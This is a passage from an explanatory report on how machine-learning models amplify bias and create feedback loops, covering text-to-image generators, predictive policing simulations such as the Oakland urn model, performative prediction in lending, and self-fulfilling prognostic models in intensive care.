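An image generator, which makes pictures from written prompts, can appear to amplify a bias because the prompts used to test it are worded differently from the captions in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator whose training data are public. About 25% of the engineers in its training pictures were women, compared with 10% of those it generated. However, the training captions often mentioned gender, while the test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not. Among training pictures whose captions did not mention gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

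The difference arises because people are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions specified gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics were women, dropping the captions that mention gender would leave about 6 women and 56 men. Women's share would fall from 20% to about 10% before any training.

Seshadri and colleagues compared training pictures with generated pictures for 62 occupations. They measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split between men and women, and left out occupations where the skew had reversed.

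| Training pictures used in the comparison | Average apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |

Using the training captions themselves as prompts produced minimal amplification. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. The remaining 4.35 points varied widely with the prompt, from 1.1 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.7 for "A portrait photo of". Whatever the cause, a user who types a short prompt still gets a smaller share of women among engineers than the full training data contain.

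As with the nurses and doctors, the amount of amplification in generated pictures depends partly on how developers turn what a model has learned into an output. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings of this process, such as how strongly it follows the prompt and how much fresh noise it adds, and found that the same trained model could produce pictures that were more or less biased than its data.

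### Newer image and language models

Recent studies often compare the output of image generators with employment statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that women's share was on average 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. Women are 48% of scientists in the US figures but 1% to 18% of those in the generated pictures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found that image generators exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male jobs but were statistically indistinguishable from the labour data in stereotypically female jobs.

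Neither comparison can show that training amplified a bias. If few of the scientists in the training pictures were women, a model could produce the same result by copying its data. Roos and colleagues warn against treating real-world statistics as if they described the training data.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for language models. Wang and Russakovsky had a tool based on BERT, an early language model from Google, fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. They then measured T → A amplification in the same answers against three baselines. It was 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 compared with US labour statistics.

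*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models exaggerate human bias rather than just reflect it. The commentary cites research on moral decisions, judgements of character from faces, and dialect. In the dialect research, several models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs than speakers of Standard American English who said the same things. The stereotypes behind these choices were more negative than the ones people openly express today.

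This evidence is stronger on how models differ from people than on what training does, because people's answers in an experiment are not the text a model learned from. A 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, cited as evidence of amplification, compared generated images with real-world statistics. Roos and colleagues use that comparison as their example of a baseline that cannot separate amplification from copying. The commentary also describes models that developed preferences between newly invented groups whose members were equally good candidates. The models could not have copied those preferences from their data because the groups were new.

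A language model is also trained in several stages. It first learns from a huge collection of text, and developers then adjust it with examples and human ratings of its answers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that each stage could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias, and that researchers lack studies that trace these effects through the whole process. They add that even for image generators, no current training method reliably makes the model show a chosen share of women in a profession, and that matching the training data to that share is not enough.

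## What happens when predictions decide where the next data are collected?

When an organisation uses a model's predictions to decide where to look next, a mistaken prediction can stop anyone from collecting the evidence against it.

### Outcomes that only a decision reveals

A lender's repayment records are "selective labels", a term from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing or commit another crime only if the judge releases that person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that courts' risk-assessment tools exist to predict these two outcomes.

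The closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on it to 1983. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. Suppose 100 patients are having a heart attack and a screening model flags 60 of them. Doctors order the confirming test for 54 of those 60, but for only 10 of the 40 the model missed. The hospital then has 64 confirmed heart attacks on record, and the model flagged 54 of them. Based on those records, the model appears to catch 84% of heart attacks, when it catches 60%.

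Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and has the model pick the 10 riskiest to detain. The court knows what happened to the other 80, because the judge released them. If 8 of them missed a hearing, compared with 12 of the stricter judge's 80, the model did better at the same rate of release. But nobody can test the model on the 10 people the lenient judge detained. The same problem arises with newer AI systems. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating these systems come from the decisions the systems are supposed to improve.

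A court can at least count its missing outcomes, since it knows how many people it detained. Police cannot count the crimes missing from their data. If no officer sees a drug sale and nobody reports it, the database has no record of it, so an area without patrols can appear to have no crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol's software marks the city squares with the highest predicted crime for extra patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the published formula for a square's predicted rate:

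predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θω e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's long-run crime rate, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. With θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1, for example, a crime adds 0.05 crimes a day to the prediction at first and about 0.025 a day one week later.

The formula gives the same weight to a burglary that a householder reports and a drug deal that an officer comes across on patrol. Ensign and colleagues call the first a reported incident and the second a discovered incident. The difference matters because the software influences where officers discover crime but does not determine who calls the police.

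In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what would happen if this algorithm learned from data on drug crime in Oakland, California. To avoid relying on police data for their own estimate of drug use, they applied a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up, and estimated how many residents of each area used drugs. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

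Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a pattern that was already in the records, and Lum and Isaac described it as "predicting future policing, not future crime". This first test contained no loop, because the simulated patrols found no new crimes.

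In the simulation, police found 20% more crime in every square the algorithm targeted, and these extra crimes were added to the data for the following days. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest then grew larger than it did without the additions. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that the estimate assumed people take drugs at home, which is not always true. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use real PredPol predictions, and that independent tests are rare because vendors have not published their raw data. Lum replied to some of the criticism in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime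 because health surveys offered a comparison that did not depend on the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near the user's home.

Lum also argued that the loop does not depend on the estimate of drug use. Even if police records were representative at first, they would become unrepresentative once officers went to the targeted squares and found additional crime there. This is right if patrols add records, as they do for drug offences, but it is less clear for burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims.

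### An urn with balls of two colours

Ensign and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one each day. An urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. An area with 70% of the recorded crimes therefore has a 70% chance of getting that day's patrol. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that area's colour goes into the urn.

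Suppose the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so only the discoveries matter. The first is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, the urn has two red balls and one black, and the next discovery has a 2/3 chance of coming from A too. After two discoveries the possibilities are:

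3 red, 1 black: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
2 red, 2 black: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3
1 red, 3 black: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The areas have the same amount of crime, but there is a two-thirds chance that one already has three times as many records as the other.

Later patrols do not tend to correct the difference. If a share p of the n balls is red, the next ball added is red with probability p, so the expected share of red balls afterwards is:

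(np + p) / (n + 1) = p

On average the share stays where it is. As the urn fills up, each new ball also matters less, so the share gradually settles. Ensign and colleagues use an earlier mathematical result to show where. The long-run share is a random draw from Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. This is a distribution over the values from 0 to 1, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to:

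x^(n_r − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_b − 1)

With one ball of each colour at the start, both exponents are zero and every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. More starting records narrow the range of likely shares but do not correct it. With 609 records from A and 379 from B, A would end up with about 62% of the patrols, give or take 3 points, even though the two areas had equal crime. The crime rate does not affect the result because it is not in the formula.

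### A small difference in crime

The result changes if the two areas have different crime rates. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give B 11/21, or 52.4%. But the odds that the next record comes from B are:

(records from B / records from A) × (11% / 10%)

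If the areas start with equal numbers of records, 52.4% of the new records come from B, which is the correct share. But once B has 52.4% of all records, it gets more patrols and supplies 54.8% of the new ones. B's share of the new records is always a little higher than its share of the old ones, until it reaches 100%. The difference in crime affects the urn twice, because B gets more patrols for its extra crime and each patrol there is also more likely to find something. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols end up in B, even if A starts with more records.

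B's share of the records can grow very slowly. On average, B's records grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power 1.1. If both areas start with 100 records, B will have two thirds of the total when A has 102,400 and B has 204,800. One officer making one visit a day would need almost 8,000 years to collect that many records. B's share grows faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, as PredPol does.

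A police force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would also send every patrol to B, because a visit there is more likely to find one. But this would leave A without patrols despite having nearly as much crime as B, and the police could no longer learn from patrols whether crime in A had risen.

Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's study. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day. The next area had 379 past incidents and an estimated 2.82 a day. The first area's correct share of patrols was therefore 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7%, but its starting share, based on the records, was 61.6%. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, the researchers gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each, and the first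 area's share of patrols converged to 100%. The same happened when they compared that area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 past incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day, although the first area's correct share was then 61.0%.

### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report crimes from an area that no officer visits, which keeps the area in the data. Let w be the weight of discovered incidents and 1 − w the weight of reported ones, and suppose that both reflect the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. If A gets a share x of the patrols, the average additions to the urn in each round are:

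from A: λ_A × (wx + 1 − w)
from B: λ_B × (w(1 − x) + 1 − w)

The mix in the urn settles when A's share of these additions equals x. Solving for x using the crime rates of the two Oakland areas with the most records gives the following results.

| Weight of discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols for the first area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
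| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues simulated the case with equal weights and also found that the urn settled closer to the correct share without reaching it. The error fell from 5 points in the starting records to about 3. With enough accurate reports, the loop can therefore remove part of an existing bias, but not all of it.

Residents' reports are often inaccurate in ways that differ between areas, as the survey from Bogotá showed, but they can still depend less on patrols than officers' own discoveries do. Forecasters can also leave out the records that depend most on police activity. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) used only selected offences and emergency calls for a field trial in Pittsburgh, and excluded arrests and drug offences.

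### Discarding records to correct the count

Ensign and colleagues' correction removes the double counting. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws another ball from the urn and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If A has a share p of the balls, the chance of adding a record on a given day is:

from A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
from B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

Both lines contain the factor p(1 − p), so the ratio of new records from A and B is λ_A to λ_B, no matter how unevenly the police have divided their patrols. The rule amounts to discarding each record with a probability equal to its area's share of the patrols.

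For example, suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and find a crime on 10% of visits to each. They discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each area.

With this rule, the urn appeared to settle at the correct shares in the Oakland simulations. The same filter can be placed in front of existing software without changing it. Ensign and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated years of PredPol, again with pairs of Oakland areas. The shares of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value without the filter, but fluctuated around it with the filter, although the results were still noisy.

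In the example, the correction discards 82 of the 100 records, although weighting each record suitably would have a similar effect without the loss. The correction works only if every area gets some patrols. If all patrols go to A, the rule discards every discovery from A, and there are none from B. Ensign and colleagues avoided this in their PredPol test by choosing each day's area at random, with the odds set by the predictions. Police forces that patrol only the top-ranked squares have no discoveries from the other squares to use in the correction.

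The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding and recording crime everywhere, because it recovers the rate at which they find crime rather than the crime rate itself. Suppose two areas, A and B, have equal crime, but officers record half of the offences in A when they visit and a quarter of those in B. The corrected urn would then send two thirds of the patrols to A. When the data include residents' reports, those must reflect true crime rates as well. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result.

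### Hotspots from random crime

In the urn model, two identical areas can diverge by chance. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, found a similar effect with PredPol's formula. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Any crime could be recorded, but this was more likely in squares with high predictions, because more officers would go there. The feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one, although crime was still random.

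Chapman and colleagues argue that the choice of model can create a biased loop by itself, since PredPol's formula assumes that one crime leads to others nearby. But when they ran the formula without letting patrols add records, it correctly treated the crimes as random and no hotspots formed, so the formula needed those records to produce the loop. The squares also did not separate into two groups when the background recording rate was higher and patrols could add less.

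The amount of crime also mattered. One of the settings that produced a loop had an average of 10 crimes a day in every square. When Chapman and colleagues used much lower numbers, based on police data from England, they found less self-reinforcement, but the predictions also had little relation to true crime, and they called these results inconclusive.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Simulations depend on what researchers assume about police behaviour. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) looked at what officers did in a real trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the forecasting method that the trial tested.

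Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and colleagues left out the days when no analyst was available, which left 510 test days across the three divisions, 249 of them with the algorithm's map.

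The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two types of day (p = 0.70 for whole divisions and 0.40 inside the target boxes). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The total number of arrests in each division was about the same, or slightly lower, with the algorithm.

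Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. But if patrols caused officers to record more crimes, dividing by the crime count would make the increase in arrests look smaller than it was.

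The trial did not test for a long-run loop. It switched between the algorithm and the analysts from day to day in the same divisions, so any effect of one day's patrols on the records could influence later maps from both. The comparison would also miss any bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. Brantingham and colleagues say that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

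The algorithm's data were also much less exposed to a feedback loop than Oakland's drug records, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts. The trial therefore does not contradict the Oakland simulation. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests, or crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

### When patrols deter crime

Patrols can also prevent some of the crimes they are sent to find, an effect the urn model leaves out. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured this effect in an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. Police saw only the new boxes from then on, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that police received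 with boxes of similar predicted risk that they never saw.

Sending police a box, an area where the software predicted crime, reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime in the data. An area's future predictions fall if patrols prevent burglaries, but rise if patrols produce more records of minor offences and the software uses those records.

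Jabri also found that patrols widened the racial disparity in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. For violent crime, the disparity widened because arrests of White people fell. These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles trial, because the trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared places that police were told to patrol with similar places that they were not. Patrols based on a human analyst's map could widen the same disparities.

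### Predictive policing against an older method

Police without predictive software usually send patrols to places with many recorded crimes. This practice, called hot spots policing, can also create a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar and colleagues, used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with two versions of hot spots policing. One version mapped where crime had been densest over the past month, and the other used a longer period that began with a year of records.

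The simulation started in January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood they patrolled, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 87.5%. Detected crimes went into the data for the next day's forecast. The researchers tried eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and detected crimes alone or together with residents' reports.

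Averaged over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of patrols, and in six when measured by patrols relative to crime. But its advantage tended to shrink. On the last day, the long-memory version of hot spots policing was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's bias also grew in more settings than the other methods' bias did, and usually faster.

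| Settings, out of eight, in which inequality grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, long memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when the data included all crimes. In the all-crimes case, eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. The pattern in Oakland therefore may not hold when the same algorithm is used in another city or with other types of crime.

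Semsar and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank only where one group's neighbourhoods started with more patrols but patrols were shifting towards the other group's. Such a gap can fall to zero and then grow in the opposite direction, so a shrinking gap does not always mean that the loop has become harmless.

The simulation treated the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it inherited any bias in those records. It also left out deterrence. Real crime patterns changed during the 300 days, and the researchers did not run the simulation longer because those changes would have become hard to separate from the effects of the loop.

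## What happens when predictions change the people and outcomes being measured?

If police send a patrol because of a forecast and it deters a burglary, the forecast has changed whether the crime happens as well as what is recorded. Similarly, drivers change routes in response to traffic forecasts, and a bank that charges more to borrowers it considers risky makes their loans harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mathematical framework for predictions that change the people or outcomes they predict, which it calls performative. Unlike selective labels, which leave gaps in the data, performative prediction can produce bias even when every record is complete and correct.

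Standard theory assumes that a model's cases come from a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the population depend on the model. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the cases that result when an organisation acts on that model's predictions. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data follows this rule:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

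Each new model is therefore the best fit to data that the previous model helped to produce.

### Loans that follow the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank sets interest rates by predicted repayment, so that a better prediction means a cheaper loan. On identical terms, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Because of the interest rates, every point by which a prediction lies above or below 50% moves the real repayment rate by 0.3 points in the same direction:

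actual rate = rate on identical terms + 0.3 × (predicted rate − 50%)

The first model trains on loans with identical terms, and each later model trains on the previous round.

| Round | Predicted repayment, A and B | Actual repayment, A and B | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 63% and 37% | 26 points |
| 2 | 63% and 37% | 63.9% and 36.1% | 27.8 points |
| 3 | 63.9% and 36.1% | 64.2% and 35.8% | 28.3 points |
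| Settled | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 28.6 points |

In the last row, retraining returns the same model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. Its predictions are exactly right for both groups, so an audit that compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But the gap would be 20 points if the bank offered everyone the same terms. The other 8.6 points exist because the bank acted on the predictions.

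A different model would have a lower average squared error than the stable one. By the formula in *Performative Prediction*, the bank would minimize this error by predicting 75% for A and 25% for B. Actual repayment would then be 67.5% and 32.5%, a gap of 35 points. These predictions are wrong by 7.5 points for each group, but they push both repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A developer who accounted for the model's influence and aimed only for accuracy would therefore treat group B worse than one who kept retraining.

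### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Their condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The other two describe the measure of error: β limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its lowest point. If two different models are each retrained on the data they produce, then:

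distance between them afterwards ≤ (ε × β / γ) × distance before

When ε is smaller than γ/β, the multiplier is below 1, and the models converge from any starting point. In the loan example, each change is 0.3 times the one before, so the prediction for group A rises by 3 points, then 0.9, then 0.27.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts could behave this way if every driver followed them, since drivers would crowd onto roads forecast to be clear and avoid those forecast to be jammed.

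Perdomo and colleagues also show that when sensitivity is low and some further conditions hold, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest error. In other cases the two can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes one where retraining settles on the model with the highest error on the data it produces.

The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but real effects often accumulate. A borrower who defaults on an expensive loan is poorer the next year, so repayment rates would not return to their original level even if interest rates did.

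### When a forecast decides who gets treated

Medical predictions can be self-fulfilling in a more drastic way. Suppose 40% of a group of patients survive with treatment and 10% survive without it. A hospital is short of equipment and treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival with treatment is at least 30%. An accurate model would predict 40%, and the patients would be treated. But this hospital's model was trained on few such patients and predicts 25%.

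| First prediction | Decision | Survivors per 100 patients | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Treat | 40 | 40% |
| 25% | Withhold treatment | 10 | 10% |

Both retrained models are stable and accurate on their own data. An initial error of 15 points has led to 30 more deaths per 100 patients, and the new records appear to confirm that the patients had little chance of survival. Collecting more of these records would not reveal the mistake, because none of the patients received treatment. The loan model would have converged to the same result from any starting point, but the hospital's cutoff turns a small difference in prediction into a large difference in outcome, so the first model's error can become permanent.

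A common performance test can make the harmful model look better. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the hospital also has a second group of 100 patients, 70% of whom survive with treatment, and the model correctly ranks them above the first group. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only the second group. Counting correctly ranked pairs, plus half of the tied ones, gives:

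Before: (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900 pairs = 0.65
After: (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 pairs = 0.81

The score rose because 30 more patients died in the group that the model had ranked lower.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can harm patients and still predict well. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer terminally ill cancer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat those expected to live longest, which it predicts from how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited and gives it to those who do not. The difference in survival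 between the two groups widens, and the model still ranks patients well by survival.

Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Patients treated under the new rule | Earlier practice | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
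| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table's results hold only when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. They still show that a hospital cannot judge a model by its AUC alone.

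Another standard test is calibration, which compares predicted rates with observed ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. A model that changes outcomes will therefore become badly calibrated, whether it saves lives or causes deaths. Retraining restores calibration in both cases. In the first example, the retrained model's prediction of 10% is perfectly calibrated.

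*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop might develop over 15 years. In its example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, such patients do not get ECMO, and more of them die. The next model predicts a 0% chance. The technology may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital cannot tell because it has no new cases in which they received ECMO.

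A self-fulfilling prediction can block learning even when it does no harm. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withhold treatment because they predict a patient will die, and the patient would have died even with treatment, the prediction does not change the outcome. But the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved the patient, so doctors cannot tell from the data which case they are seeing.

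*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at cases where doctors treated patients despite a poor prediction. These cases would be more informative, but they may also mislead. If doctors mostly make exceptions for patients who look stronger than their scores suggest, the results will overstate how much treatment would help others with poor predictions.

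### Retraining on intensive care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 real intensive care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The researchers assumed that if a model wrongly predicted death and the doctor believed it, the patient would get only comfort care and die. The next model would train on that death. Wrong predictions of survival changed no outcomes, because those patients would die despite treatment.

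The researchers set the initial model to flag 20% of the patients who would survive. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, so the model would wrongly flag 180 of them. If doctors always followed the model, the records would show 280 deaths instead of 100.

When users fully trusted the model, the share of false alarms kept rising as the researchers updated it, even though they reset its cutoff after every update to bring the share back to 20%. The reset failed because it relied partly on records that the model had corrupted. In one test, the AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but its cutoff had moved, so it wrongly flagged more and more of those who would have lived.

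Retraining normally improves outdated models, but it can make them worse when there is a feedback loop. Adam and colleagues compared a model updated every year with one trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone. The updated model did much better without the loop but worse with it. Training only on the latest data, which helps a model adapt to real changes in a hospital, was among the worst methods with the loop because it discarded the records from before the loop began. False alarms increased more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement instead of the model. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. It assumes that every patient denied treatment would die, which makes the loop stronger than it would usually be.

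Hospitals often use predictions to prevent deaths. A warning may lead doctors to save a patient, whose record then combines dangerous symptoms with a good outcome. A model retrained on such records will underestimate how dangerous the symptoms are. Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a victim of its own success. More effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate, so a hospital may abandon the model.

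With the figures from the first example, this can become a cycle if the hospital reverses its rule and treats only patients with a predicted survival below 30%. Without treatment 10% survive, so the model predicts 10%, the patients get treatment, and 40% survive. If the next model trains only on these records, it predicts 40%, the patients lose their treatment, and survival falls back to 10%. The predictions alternate, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example.

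Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated models of this kind with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the three situations they studied, and I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results.

| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
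| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that the researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model catches, at 90% in the retraining test. Once successful treatment had weakened the link between symptoms and death, the model could catch the same share of deaths only by raising more false alarms. This lowered its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.

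The second situation shows that a feedback loop can involve more than one model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the first model changes the records the second learns from. The team that builds the second model may not know the first exists. Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of the patients whose care a prediction has influenced.

These simulations measured only overall accuracy, but the same mechanism could produce differences between groups. If doctors responded to warnings more often for one group, that group's symptoms would come to look less dangerous in the records. A retrained model that could recognise the group would then give it fewer warnings, even though the earlier warnings had worked.

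### People who respond to a rule

In the medical examples, doctors act on the prediction and patients have little say, but applicants for jobs, loans and university places can respond to the decision rule themselves. Microsoft Research's account of *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020) describes a hypothetical university that admits students by their scores on the SAT, an American entrance test. Academically qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. The university sets a single cutoff at 1400.

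Qualified students in the first group who score between 1200 and 1400 are now below the cutoff. Becoming qualified is less likely to get members of this group admitted, so fewer of them make the effort. The next year, the university sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises the cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group more. The later data correctly show that fewer of its members are qualified, but the university's rule helped cause the decline.

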